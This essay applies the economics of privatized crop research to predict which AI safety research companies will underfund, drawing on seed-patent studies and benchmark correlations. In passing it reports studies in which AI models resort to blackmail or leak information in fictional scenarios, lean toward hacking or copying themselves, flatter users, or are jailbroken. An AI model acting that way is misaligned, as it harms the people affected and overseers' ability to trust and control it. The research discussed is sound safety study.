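# Which AI safety research private labs are likely to underfund: predictions from the privatization of crop research

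## How private firms came to lead crop research and AI research

Crop research is the breeding of new plant varieties and the study of how best to grow them. In the United States, government departments and state colleges built up most of this work from the 1860s on, and companies took on a growing share over the twentieth century. Research on the most capable AI systems has also shifted toward companies, in little more than a decade. Economists have studied the shift in crop research for much longer, and have recorded which crops and kinds of work companies took up and which they left alone. Their findings may help predict how AI companies will treat safety research, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm.

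### Public goods, spillovers and appropriability

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and from which it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues distinguish this from a club good in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. People can also share a club good without using it up, but its owner can exclude others, as the publisher of a subscription journal does. A research finding is a public good when it is published in an open journal, but a club good with one member when a company keeps it in its internal files.

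A spillover is a benefit from research that goes to people or firms who did not pay for it. The usual beneficiary is a competitor who reads the result and uses it.

Appropriability is how much of the benefit of research its funder can collect, for example by charging for the result. A cinema collects much of what a film is worth to its audience by selling tickets, while a town that puts on fireworks collects nothing from people watching on a hill.

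The two halves of crop research, breeding and agronomy, differ sharply in how easily their results can be sold. A breeder crosses plants and selects among the offspring over many seasons to produce a variety that can be sold as seed. An agronomist studies how best to grow crops, including rotation, tillage, timing and pest management, and often produces advice, such as sowing two weeks later or planting beans after maize. Farmers can pass that advice on to one another for free.

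### From experiment stations to seed companies

*U.S. Agricultural R&D in an Era of Falling Public Funding* (Clancy, Fuglie and Heisey, 2016) explains that American farmers had no means to run formal research, so government ran it for them. In 1862 Congress created the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and passed the Morrill Act, which founded the land-grant colleges to teach agriculture and engineering. The Hatch Act of 1887 added a network of state experiment stations, and the Smith-Lever Act of 1914 created an extension service to bring research results to farmers.

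Maize was the first major field crop in which private firms came to lead research. In the 1930s breeders developed commercially viable maize hybrids, which are crosses whose saved seed yields poorly, so farmers buy new seed each year. Private companies accounted for 40% of research spending on improving maize by 1960 and 62% by 1984, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *The Seed Industry in U.S. Agriculture*. Wheat, by contrast, is a pure-line crop, whose saved seed produces plants like the parent, so farmers can replant it without paying the breeder.

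Legal changes later gave breeders some of the protection that biology had not. The Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 gave them exclusive rights over new varieties grown from seed, and a 1985 ruling allowed ordinary patents on plants. Companies began to breed more nonhybrid crops, and Clancy and colleagues report that public programs in those crops then closed or shrank. They also cite new commercial products from molecular biology, the opening of foreign markets, and falling public budgets as causes. *Public Sector Plant Breeding in a Privatizing World* (Heisey, Srinivasan and Thirtle, 2001) describes a similar shift in many industrialized countries. Britain even sold its state plant breeding institute in 1987.

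Private firms' share of American agricultural research spending rose from slightly under half in the 1960s to 58.7% in 1996. These totals include farm machinery, chemicals and food processing, and the shift was much larger in plant breeding. In 1996 dollars, private spending on plant breeding rose from about $40 million in 1960 to $554 million in 1996. Public spending on comparable work, which the USDA Economic Research Service can only approximate, rose from roughly $228 million to $267 million, and private spending overtook it around 1987.

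Private companies also employed most of the scientists working in plant breeding. Kenneth Frey of Iowa State University surveyed the country's plant breeders for 1994, and 584 of the 690 seed companies on his list replied. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Plant Breeding Research and Development* reports that 1,499 of the 2,241 scientist-years he counted were in private companies, 529 in state experiment stations and 213 in USDA. Between 1990 and 1994, the companies gained 160 scientist-years, while the state stations lost 12.5.

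The later spending figures come from a series that uses different estimates of company spending, so they are not directly comparable with the 58.7% figure. In this series, public institutions did about half of all food and agricultural research from 1970 to 2008, but less than 30% by 2013. Clancy and colleagues attribute the drop to both a fall in public research of about 20% after inflation and a 64% rise in private research between 2008 and 2013. Nearly half of the private research concerned food products rather than farming. Even so, by 2010 private research on seed, chemicals, machinery and other farm inputs exceeded all public agricultural research.

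No complete estimate of the private share of agricultural research spending exists for any recent year. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural and Food Research and Development Expenditures in the United States* covers public spending through 2021 but spending by farm-input companies only through 2014, because the industries have changed too much for the old method. Keith Fuglie, an economist who helped build these estimates, told a forum that U.S. public funding fell by roughly a third between 2002 and 2021, while China's rose well above the U.S. level (AgroLatam, May 2026).

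Since then the cuts have reached staff. USDA lost 21% of its workforce in 2025, according to *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026). The department's reorganization plan aims to cut the Agricultural Research Service, its main in-house research agency, by 43% and the institute that funds university research by 39%. Those targets became public through a lawsuit that unions, local governments and nonprofit groups filed in July 2026 (Davies, *USDA's reorganization plans for FNA, ARS, other agencies unlawful, groups claim*). In October a federal judge found that closing USDA's largest research campus, in Beltsville, Maryland, was likely illegal and halted the closure until at least December 11 (SEJ, *USDA Scientists Get Reprieve From Lab Closures, But For How Long?*, 2026). The administration still intends to close the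 campus (Chu, *Future of Beltsville Agricultural Research Center remains murky*, 2026). Such cuts raise the private share of research even if companies don't spend more.

Companies and public institutions concentrate on different kinds of agricultural research, so private work has not simply replaced public work. Clancy and colleagues find that the private sector does almost all research on farm machinery and food manufacturing, while the public sector does nearly all research on the environment, nutrition and food safety. Both work on plants, but much of the private effort goes into new traits, pesticides and other products, while much of the public effort goes into field practices, pest populations and soils.

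### Industry's share of AI research

The companies that develop the most capable AI models are usually called labs. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 on it for 2025. Industry produced 87, or 91.6%, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. The list somewhat favors industry, since a model can qualify by having over a million monthly users or by costing more than a million dollars to train. It is a good measure of who builds large systems, but not of who comes up with new ideas.

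Computing power explains much of the gap between private labs and universities. The computation used to train notable models doubles about every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The same paper cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which also notes that the labs hold internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. Outside researchers may therefore be unable even to examine the most capable systems.

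AI researchers have followed the computers into industry. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rather than academia rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (2025).

Universities still publish far more AI research than companies do. Academic institutions produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry produced 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI. Universities also lead in papers on foundation models, the large general models on which others build applications. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 of these papers to academic institutions and 1,425 to industry, though Google and Microsoft each wrote more than any university. The number of industry papers among the year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from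 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

That fall could mean that labs now do less fundamental research, or that they do as much but publish less of it. Developers have become more secretive. They released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Anyone who judges the labs' research by their papers will miss some of it, probably a growing share.

### Why economists expect too little safety research

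Safety research includes two large fields, alignment and evaluation. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, while evaluation research looks for ways to measure what a system can do and how it tends to behave. Bengio and colleagues judge current evaluation methods unreliable for measuring either. In an example they give, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Evaluation research could design a test that catches this change, and alignment research could find a way to train a model that sounds kind and stays accurate.

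A firm underfunds research when it spends less than the benefits to everyone would justify, even if it spends a great deal. One reason to expect AI labs to underfund safety research is that their systems can harm people who are not their customers, such as a person depicted in intimate images made without their consent. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure, and argue that the incentive to prevent harm is even weaker when harms are spread across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace. Competition adds to the problem, because a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

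Spillovers are a separate reason for labs to underfund safety research, and would apply even if every lab paid for all the harm its own systems did. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive behavior in models would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five labs. The work is worth doing because the labs would gain $20 million together, but no single lab would gain enough to fund it alone, and each would rather wait for another to pay. Blomquist and colleagues make the general argument that companies free-ride on safety because its benefits are a public good that no company can fully capture, while the costs fall on the company that acts. A lab can keep its method secret, but then the other four go without it, and the lab gains little from secrecy if the method wins no customers.

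Returns on agricultural research are some evidence that the shortfall is real. Estimates of the return to society on public agricultural research mostly lie between 20% and 60% a year, with a median of 40%, according to Clancy and colleagues. If governments and firms had already funded every worthwhile project, returns would be much closer to those on ordinary investments. One estimate of the return on private crop research, in the USDA Economic Research Service's survey, is higher still, at 90%, so the shortfall may extend to work that companies do fund. These are returns on past research, though, and additional spending may earn less.

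Under this theory, labs may still fund some safety research. Customers want models that follow instructions and do not embarrass them, and will pay for that. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also advance a system's capabilities, which gives a lab something to sell. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a theoretical market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of its investment. Competition generally leads the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit.

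More research might also do little good unless developers use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

A funder cannot use the general argument to predict whether labs will neglect, say, interpretability more than the testing of chatbots in minor languages. Crop research can help because economists have traced neglect there to particular features of the work: farmers can replant the seed, the crop has few paying growers, the results are far from any product, or the research produces knowledge about using a product rather than the product itself. This suggests, though it still has to be tested, that labs will tend to underfund safety research that shares those features.

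This is an argument by analogy, and the two cases differ in important ways. Bad seed mostly hurts the farmer who bought it, who can buy elsewhere next year, whereas a dangerous AI system can hurt people who never dealt with the lab. This difference should make neglect worse in AI. Two others should reduce it. There are only a few leading labs, so each keeps a larger part of any shared benefit than one small seed company among hundreds, and some of the labs' founders and staff took up the work because they feared the technology. If labs kept spending heavily on safety work that they gave away and that did not help them sell anything, that would count against the inference from crop research to AI.

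## Whether a firm can charge for the result

A firm normally pays for research only if it expects to earn back more than it spends. Its earnings depend heavily on how much of the research's value it can capture. That share varies greatly between crops, and probably as much between kinds of safety research.

### A model of the firm's decision

The firm's reasoning fits into a short formula. It funds a project when

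s·W/(1 + r)^t − C − L > 0

W is what users would be willing to pay for the result, and s is the share of that amount that the firm collects. The result arrives after t years, and r is the firm's discount rate, the yearly rate at which it marks down future income. C is the cost of the research. L is what the firm loses if the result is unwelcome, for example because a study of its own product drives away customers or helps someone sue.

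Society gains from the same project when

B/(1 + d)^t − C > 0

B is the total benefit to everyone, including people who would never pay the firm, and d is the rate at which society discounts later benefits. L is left out because a customer who learns of a fault and buys elsewhere does not make society poorer.

In an invented example, W and B are both $100 million, the research costs $10 million, the result arrives at once and nobody minds what it is. A firm that can collect 30% of the value would receive $30 million and gain $20 million, so it goes ahead. A firm that can collect only 5% would receive $5 million and lose $5 million, so it doesn't. Society would gain $90 million from the project in either case, but a firm will fund it only if s is above 0.1.

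A firm that funds a line of research can still spend too little on it. *The Effects of the U.S. Plant Variety Protection Act* (Alston and Venner, 2000) has a similar model of a wheat breeder who decides how good a variety to aim for. The breeder does more research if the market is larger or the share collected is higher, and less if the research costs more, takes longer or faces a higher discount rate. The breeder stops when another dollar of research would bring in less than a dollar. If the share collected, s, is 0.3, the last dollar spent is worth about $3.33 to farmers.

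The evidence from crops is better for s than for any other term in the formula, because a change in American patent law suddenly raised s for some crops and hardly raised it for others.

### The patent ruling of 1985

The structure of a crop's flowers largely determines whether breeders can make hybrids of it. Wheat, barley, beans and carrots have perfect flowers, which contain both male and female organs. To make a hybrid, a breeder has to stop the plant from pollinating itself and cross it with a different parent, which is very costly or impossible in these crops. Maize, spinach, squash and cucumbers have separate male and female flowers, so breeders can cross them much more easily.

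A farmer who replants seed from a hybrid gets plants with a reshuffled mix of the parents' genes. *Flowers of Invention* (Moscona, 2026) gives the example of a hybrid whose advantage depends on just 26 genes, where a saved seed has about one chance in 67 million of matching the original in all of them. In 1982 American farmers planted saved seed on over 90% of their wheat land but on only 5% of their maize land.

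In 1985, the appeals board of the US Patent Office ruled in Ex parte Hibberd that plants could receive ordinary patents. The owner of such a patent could forbid farmers to replant saved seed. This changed little for maize breeders, whose customers already bought new seed every year, but it gave breeders of barley or beans something new to charge for. Moscona treats the ruling as a natural experiment and compares crops with perfect flowers, such as barley and beans, to the rest, before and after 1985. No ordinary plant patents existed before the ruling, so Moscona could not use patent counts to measure the change. Moscona instead obtained USDA's list of all released crop varieties through a freedom of information request and counted the new varieties of 113 crops from 1975 to 1995.

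The two groups followed similar trends until 1985. In the ten years after the ruling, the number of new varieties of perfect-flower crops rose by 119% relative to the others, though the standard error is compatible with anything from about 40% to 250%. Before the ruling, breeders had released more new varieties of the easily hybridized crops. That gap had closed by the early 1990s because releases of perfect-flower crops rose, while releases of the other crops did not fall.

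Genetic engineering was developing in the same years but is unlikely to explain the rise. Companies released genetically modified varieties only after the period studied, and the result hardly changes when Moscona accounts for the crops that later had such varieties.

Two further findings suggest that the cause was the ability to charge. Breeders of perennial crops, which live for more than two years, make few repeat sales even with a patent, and Moscona finds that the ruling had no effect on perennials, compared with a 129% rise in the other crops. Moscona also finds that just after seed companies received patents on perfect-flower crops, their daily share returns were about 0.6 percentage points higher than market movements would explain. There was almost no such difference for patents on hybrids of crops without perfect flowers, presumably because investors saw that the company could already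 make its customers come back.

Private research spending on the affected crops rose, while public spending did not detectably change. The data on private spending cover only projects that also received some public money, so they may understate the rise. The number of scientists working on these crops did not detectably change either, but spending per scientist rose. Companies also patented more harvesting equipment for these crops, a spillover from seeds to machinery.

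Yields also rose by about 11% relative to the comparison crops over ten years, though this estimate is only barely statistically significant. The increase matters because releasing many near-identical varieties would have raised the count without helping anyone.

Farmers paid for some of this. In counties whose land suits perfect-flower crops, spending on seed rose faster than elsewhere in the same state, while spending on other inputs did not. Farm profits and land values still rose in those counties. Moscona estimates that patents added 7.5%, or about $80 billion, to the value of American farmland in 2002, assuming that they did not raise land values in counties suited only to the comparison crops. Profits rose mainly in counties with large farms. Small farms that had stayed profitable by replanting their seed may have gained little or nothing.

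The comparison shows that research shifted toward the newly protected crops, but it cannot by itself show that total research grew. Moscona thinks it did, because work on other crops did not shrink and private breeding overall was expanding fast. The shift is more useful than the total for predicting what firms neglect, because it shows that firms worked more on a crop when the law let them charge for improving it.

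### Why an earlier law did little for wheat

Congress had already tried to encourage private breeding of seed crops with the Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970. Alston and Venner found almost none of the effects on wheat that its supporters had hoped for. Private spending on wheat breeding stayed small and flat. The price of wheat seed was roughly constant from the mid-1970s while the price of maize seed kept climbing, so the act does not seem to have let wheat breeders charge more for their work. In more than 20,000 yield records from field trials, varieties with a certificate under the act did no better than those without one.

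Private varieties did spread, from 3% of American wheat acreage in 1970 to 30% in the 1990s. But neither private research nor yields had responded to the act, so Alston and Venner conclude that it served mainly as a marketing tool. Public spending on wheat breeding more than doubled after inflation between 1970 and 1993, and they think the certificates, which public institutions could also obtain, contributed to the increase.

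The act gave breeders weak protection. Farmers could still save and replant protected seed, and until 1994 they could sell some of it to other farmers. Rival breeders could use a protected variety in their own crosses. To qualify, a new variety had to differ in appearance from existing ones, but it did not have to be better. One soybean apparently qualified because its flowers were a different color. A competitor could therefore bring out a close relative of a successful variety and take part of its sales.

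The two studies are consistent if the 1970 act raised s only slightly and the 1985 ruling raised it a lot. In the invented example, the firm would still lose $3 million on the research if a law raised s from 0.05 to 0.07, so it would do none, but it would do the research if a law raised s to 0.3. Moscona's share-price test supports this reading, since certificates under the 1970 act had no detectable effect on the value of the companies that received them.

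Evidence on other crops is more mixed. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Incentives for Private Investment in Agricultural Research* reports that private investment in breeding some nonhybrid crops, especially soybeans, rose significantly around the time of the act. But Alston and Venner point out that soybean acreage and prices were rising in the same years. A growing market (a larger W) could have attracted companies even without the act.

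Wheat should have benefited from the 1985 ruling, yet Alston and Venner report that there were about as many private wheat breeders in 1994 as in 1982. Moscona's result is an average over many crops, so wheat may be an exception. Alston and Venner also describe obstacles to enforcing the 1970 act that a patent would not remove. Wheat is grown over such a vast area that it is hard to tell whose variety is in a given field, and suing farmers is expensive and makes a company unpopular. A legal right raises s only if the firm can find out who is using its invention and make them pay.

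### How a lab can collect without patents

For the method for detecting deceptive behavior discussed earlier, C is $10 million and W is $20 million, or $4 million for each of five labs. A lab that develops the method only for its own use has an s of 0.2 and loses $6 million. If it held an enforceable patent, it might license the method to the other four labs for $3 million each. Including the value of its own use, it would then gain $16 million, which raises s to 0.8 and leaves a profit of $6 million.

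Labs can patent some of their methods, but they face a worse version of the wheat breeder's problem. Rivals train their models in their own data centers, where nobody else can see which methods they use. Moscona suggests that in fields other than seeds, trade secrets may serve much of the same purpose as patents. The arguments below about labs are based on the nature of their business and are weaker evidence than the seed data.

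Secrecy can work well for hybrid maize because a company can sell the cross while keeping the parent lines to itself. The USDA Economic Research Service lists trade secret law as the protection for hybrid seed. Similarly, a lab that sells access to its model over the internet can give customers answers without showing them the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) or the recipe used to train it. Rivals can still capture some of the value by training their own models on those answers or hiring people who know the recipe. A lab that publishes its weights gives up much of this protection.

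Secrecy works best for long, detailed know-how, such as the choice of training data, the instructions to human graders and the hundreds of small adjustments that make a model pleasant to use. It works badly for a finding that fits into one sentence. If researchers discover that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, they can pass it on in one conversation, just as one farmer can tell another to sow two weeks later.

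A lab can also profit from being first. If its agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) becomes more reliable six months before anyone else's, the lab can win customers in that time, and those who have built their own software around the agent may stay. This works only if customers notice the improvement within those six months. If a method cut the chance of a rare disaster from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred thousand, hardly any customer would see a difference, so the lab would gain little from having it first.

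The most important factor is probably that labs sell models rather than methods. A lab can profit from research on instruction-following without finding a buyer for the research itself, because using it in the product makes every subscription a little more attractive. The lab can't profit this way from research that leaves the product unchanged, such as a better way to measure whether models in general deceive people.

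Secrecy harms society in a way that patents don't, because a patent has to describe the invention. In Alston and Venner's model, stronger protection can lead to a better wheat variety that farmers grow on fewer acres, because the breeder raises the price. Secrecy is an extreme case, in which rivals cannot have the invention at any price. Customers who want a convenient feature can at least switch to the lab that offers it, but switching doesn't protect people from the models of labs that lack a secret safety technique, and some of those people aren't customers of any lab. Secrecy therefore gives a lab a reason to do the research but also reduces B.

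### Training on human feedback

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of safety research that a lab can charge for. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first to give answers that score highly on the second. Alignment researchers did much to develop the method as a way of making AI systems do what people want. It also helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that people were willing to pay for, such as ChatGPT.

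*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) attributes this overlap to people's preference for intelligent assistants. A model that fits their preferences better may avoid some dangerous behavior, and may also be far more capable. To find out how much of what researchers called safety was really general capability, Ren and colleagues compared scores on safety and capability benchmarks, or standard tests.

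Ren and colleagues first tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They calculated one capability score per model, using the weighted combination of tests that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the order is the same, 0 that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 that the order is reversed. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.68, and they call anything below 0.4 low. The table gives some of their results, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

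| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising models that surpass people) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Converses well, according to a language model acting as judge | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
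| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people use to obtain harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help to make weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study rose strongly with capability. A lab that cared only about building a more capable model would have improved these scores anyway, and could have advertised the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Chatbot Arena is the most interesting case for predicting what labs will fund, because its users vote for the model they prefer, which is close to choosing the one they would buy.

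In the lower rows of the table, more capable models did worse. They were more likely to agree with what the user already believed, and they knew more that would help someone make a weapon. Making models more capable will not solve these problems, so any progress has to come from work that a lab chooses to do for that purpose.

The correlations show which scores improve as a by-product of capability. They do not directly measure s, which depends on what customers will pay for and how much of that value the lab can collect. For example, a bank would pay extra for an assistant that nobody can trick into insulting its clients, although in 2024 greater capability did not make assistants harder to trick in this way. The commercial case for safety work therefore extends beyond the upper half of the table. Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures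 anything worth having.

The correlation can also depend on how researchers score a test. Ren and colleagues looked at two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while the root mean square calibration error correlated at 0.20. A lab that funds research on "calibration" could therefore just be making its model more accurate, so the name of a research topic is a poor guide to whether the market will support it.

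### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

The models in that study are now old, but a larger study from September 2026 found the same broad division. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior tended to correlate more strongly with capability than with other tests with the same label. The correlation was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behavior, so more capable models got worse scores. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

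One of its examples is BBQ, which tests for prejudice by asking models about ambiguous social situations. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. A model can answer wrongly because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues report that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result developers publish with a new commercial model. This accuracy tends to improve as models reason better.

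Desai and colleagues also found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. Customers dislike having harmless requests refused, so a lab that only makes its model more cautious is likely to lose sales. Research that helps a model tell the two kinds of request apart would make it safer and more pleasant to use, so a lab has good commercial reasons to pay for it.

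Tests graded by a language model gave similar rankings largely because they shared that grading method, and their topics mattered less. The format of the tests may likewise explain some of the correlation between safety and capability scores.

Labs now sell agents for longer and more complicated work. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general knowledge predicted three other measures in up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Knowledge predicted success at multi-step retail tasks, with a correlation of 0.60, but had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks, at 0.08. Models with more knowledge were more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good conduct. Adding newer models, for a total of about 40, moved the jailbreak correlation to 0.34 and the conduct correlation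 to −0.16, though chance could explain both changes. A lab that makes its agents more knowledgeable can therefore expect them to complete more tasks, but not necessarily to behave better.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on any single figure of this kind. Two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across their first seven models, which looked like a strong trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The 26 models in the 2024 study are also a small sample, and the values in the middle of the table are less reliable than those at either end.

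Models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This would make sense if safety depends partly on work that only some developers do, although Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause.

*PropensityBench* (2025) comes closest to comparing safety with what customers want. It tests whether models are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or copying themselves. The correlation between models' safety scores and their user ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) was about 0.10. If users' votes are a fair guide to sales, a lab could lead the market without making its models any safer in this respect, and making them much safer might not increase its sales.

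### What labs should be willing to fund

The model and the crop evidence suggest that labs will fund safety research that improves their products, such as training models to follow instructions, reducing factual errors, cutting needless refusals and stopping outsiders from hijacking agents. Customers notice these improvements, so a lab can profit from them through ordinary sales, without a patent. Labs will do this work, though they may spend less on it than would be best for everyone because they collect only part of its value.

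Labs are likely to be much less willing to pay for results that rivals can use freely and customers never see. A lab that is short of money will probably cut that kind of work first and keep the people who train the product to behave well. Labs whose leaders care about safety for its own sake may fund the work anyway, as some universities and governments bred wheat when companies would not, but those labs have little financial reason to do so.

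## Minor crops, small languages and the size of the paying market

A firm that can charge for a result may still not do the research because too few people would pay for it. Breeding a new variety costs roughly the same whether farmers plant it on ten thousand acres or ten million. In the model of the firm's decision, the cost C stays fixed while W, the amount users would be willing to pay, grows with the number of users and their incomes.

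Suppose again that the research costs $10 million and that the firm can collect 30% of its value. The firm then profits only if the research is worth more than about $33 million to growers. If the growers of a minor crop would gain only $6 million, the research isn't worth doing, and society loses nothing when the firm doesn't fund it. If they would gain $20 million, the research would leave society $10 million better off, but the firm would lose $4 million. A small crop that gets little research is therefore not necessarily underfunded. It is underfunded if the research would be worth more than it costs but not enough to repay the firm, which in this example means a value between $10 million and about $33 million.

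Poverty widens the gap, because W measures money rather than need. For example, an American farmer might pay $50 for seed that prevents a $100 loss, while a farmer in Malawi who could lose most of the family's food for the year might have only $5 to spend. With these invented figures, a firm would see ten times as much demand from the American, who has far less at stake. IAASTD's *Global Report*, an international assessment of agricultural science, lists buyers' purchasing power among the factors that determine market size. It estimates that the world market for crop protection was worth $28 billion in 2000, and explains that firms designed the first genetically engineered traits to capture part of it and put them into crops with large markets.

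### Where private breeders work

Fuglie and Walker (2001), in *Economic Incentives and Resource Allocation in U.S. Public and Private Plant Breeding*, used Kenneth Frey's 1994 survey of American plant breeders to compare 84 crops and test what draws companies to a crop. The comparison is complicated because companies may avoid crops that state colleges already serve, and colleges may drop crops that companies take up. Fuglie and Walker therefore used simultaneous equations, which explain the numbers of private and public breeders on each crop together and allow each number to affect the other. They also used tobit regression, which suits data with many zeros, because some crops had no private breeders.

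Market size, the availability of hybrid seed, and the ease of improving the crop strongly influenced where private breeders worked. In the model, these correspond roughly to W, the share s that the firm collects, and the cost C.

Traxler (1999), in *Balancing Basic, Genetic Enhancement and Cultivar Development Research*, reports from the same survey that companies employed 579 breeders on hybrid cereals, mostly maize and sorghum, or 6.4 per million acres. On pure-line cereals such as wheat, oats and rice they employed 124, or 1.4 per million acres. These rates imply that each group covered about 90 million acres, yet companies had nearly five times as many breeders on the crops whose growers had to buy new seed. Acres are only a rough measure of a market, since an acre of maize can be worth much more than an acre of oats. Still, a large area evidently does not attract many private breeders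 unless companies can charge for their work. Traxler attributes maize's greater shift toward private breeding to both hybrid seed and the size of the market.

Comparing sorghum with maize gives a rough check on the effect of market size alone, because both have hybrids but American farmers grow much less sorghum. The USDA Economic Research Service cites estimates by the economist Zvi Griliches that research on hybrid maize returned 35% to 40% a year in 1940–55, while research on hybrid sorghum returned 20% in 1940–57. Spreading a fixed research cost over fewer acres would produce such a difference, though two crops are too few to rule out other causes.

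Fruit illustrates how the ease of improving a crop affects private breeding. A fruit tree takes years to bear and needs a lot of room, so each round of selection is slow and expensive. Stallmann reports that private fruit breeders tend to choose smaller plants that mature sooner. Congress allowed patents on some fruit plants in 1930, but Stallmann finds that this had very little effect on private investment, partly because breeders could not police growers who propagated the plants themselves.

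Public breeders made up for only some of this. Fuglie and Walker found fewer public breeders on crops that had more private ones, as one would expect if public breeders filled gaps. But public breeding also depended on market size and ease of improvement, as private breeding did, and on political influence. A crop with few growers and no supporters in the legislature could therefore lack both public and private breeders.

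### Orphan crops and the pests of poor countries

The same forces have created what agricultural researchers call orphan crops, which matter to many people but attract little research. Cassava, a starchy root, is a staple for hundreds of millions of people in the tropics. Farmers grow it from pieces of stem cut from the last crop, so a company that sold them a better variety could expect few repeat sales. Teff is a cereal with tiny grains that Ethiopians grind to make injera, a flatbread. For a seed company, s is low because saved teff seed grows into the same variety, W is low because few farmers outside Ethiopia and Eritrea grow teff, and C is high because the flowers are so small that crossing two plants is slow, skilled work.

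OECD's *An overview of global seed markets* (2018) distinguishes three sources of seed: the farmer's own harvest, public breeding and private companies. Growers of orphan crops rely mainly on seed from their own harvest. They can keep growing the crop without a seed industry, but they miss the improvements that maize growers have had.

Poor farmers who grow a major crop can also miss out on improved varieties. The insects and diseases that attack maize in Africa differ from those in the United States, so a variety that resists American pests may do little against African ones. Moscona and Sastry (2025) studied this mismatch in *Inappropriate Technology*, using data on plant varieties, patents, farm output and where crop pests and diseases occur worldwide. They found that innovation concentrates on conditions in the countries that lead in technology. New varieties spread less to places whose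 pests differ from those in the leading countries, and farms there produce less.

*Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, a plainer essay on the same research, gives the example of the maize stalk borer, an African insect whose larvae tunnel into the plant. Farmers where it lives lack technology to combat it, while research concentrates on threats in rich countries, particularly the United States.

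Moscona and Sastry estimate that this mismatch explains 15% to 20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. The estimate depends on an economic model as well as on the data, so it is less certain than the finding that research focuses on rich countries' pests. Most of the productivity gap has other causes, but the gap is so large that even 15% of it amounts to a lot of food.

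Medicine has a similar problem. Diplomatic Courier's *The Knowledge Mismatch* quotes the bioengineer Mireille Kamariza on how tests for tuberculosis and other diseases of poor countries have lagged far behind tests for diseases of rich ones.

### Which users labs have little reason to protect

Much safety work has to be repeated for each language. To test a model in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Niger, a lab needs native speakers to write harmful requests as people really would and judge whether the answers are dangerous. Training the model to do better takes many more examples. This work costs about the same whether the language has a thousand paying users or ten million.

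The crop evidence therefore suggests that labs will spend least on languages whose speakers bring in little money, even if those languages have many speakers. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, more than Japanese or German, but researchers commonly class it as a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text to train on. The argument also applies to poor people who write in English or French, if their circumstances or the dangers they face differ from those of richer users. It also covers uses that earn labs little, such as a rural clinic's use of a free chatbot or voice messages from people who cannot read.

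Scarce text is a second cause, because it makes safety work harder, much as a long wait for the first fruit makes breeding harder. Its effect is hard to separate from that of poverty, since languages whose speakers are poor tend to have less text online. Fuglie and Walker could separate market size from ease of improvement because their 84 crops differed in both. A similar study of languages would need each lab's revenue by language, which labs do not normally publish.

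### How much safety research covers languages other than English

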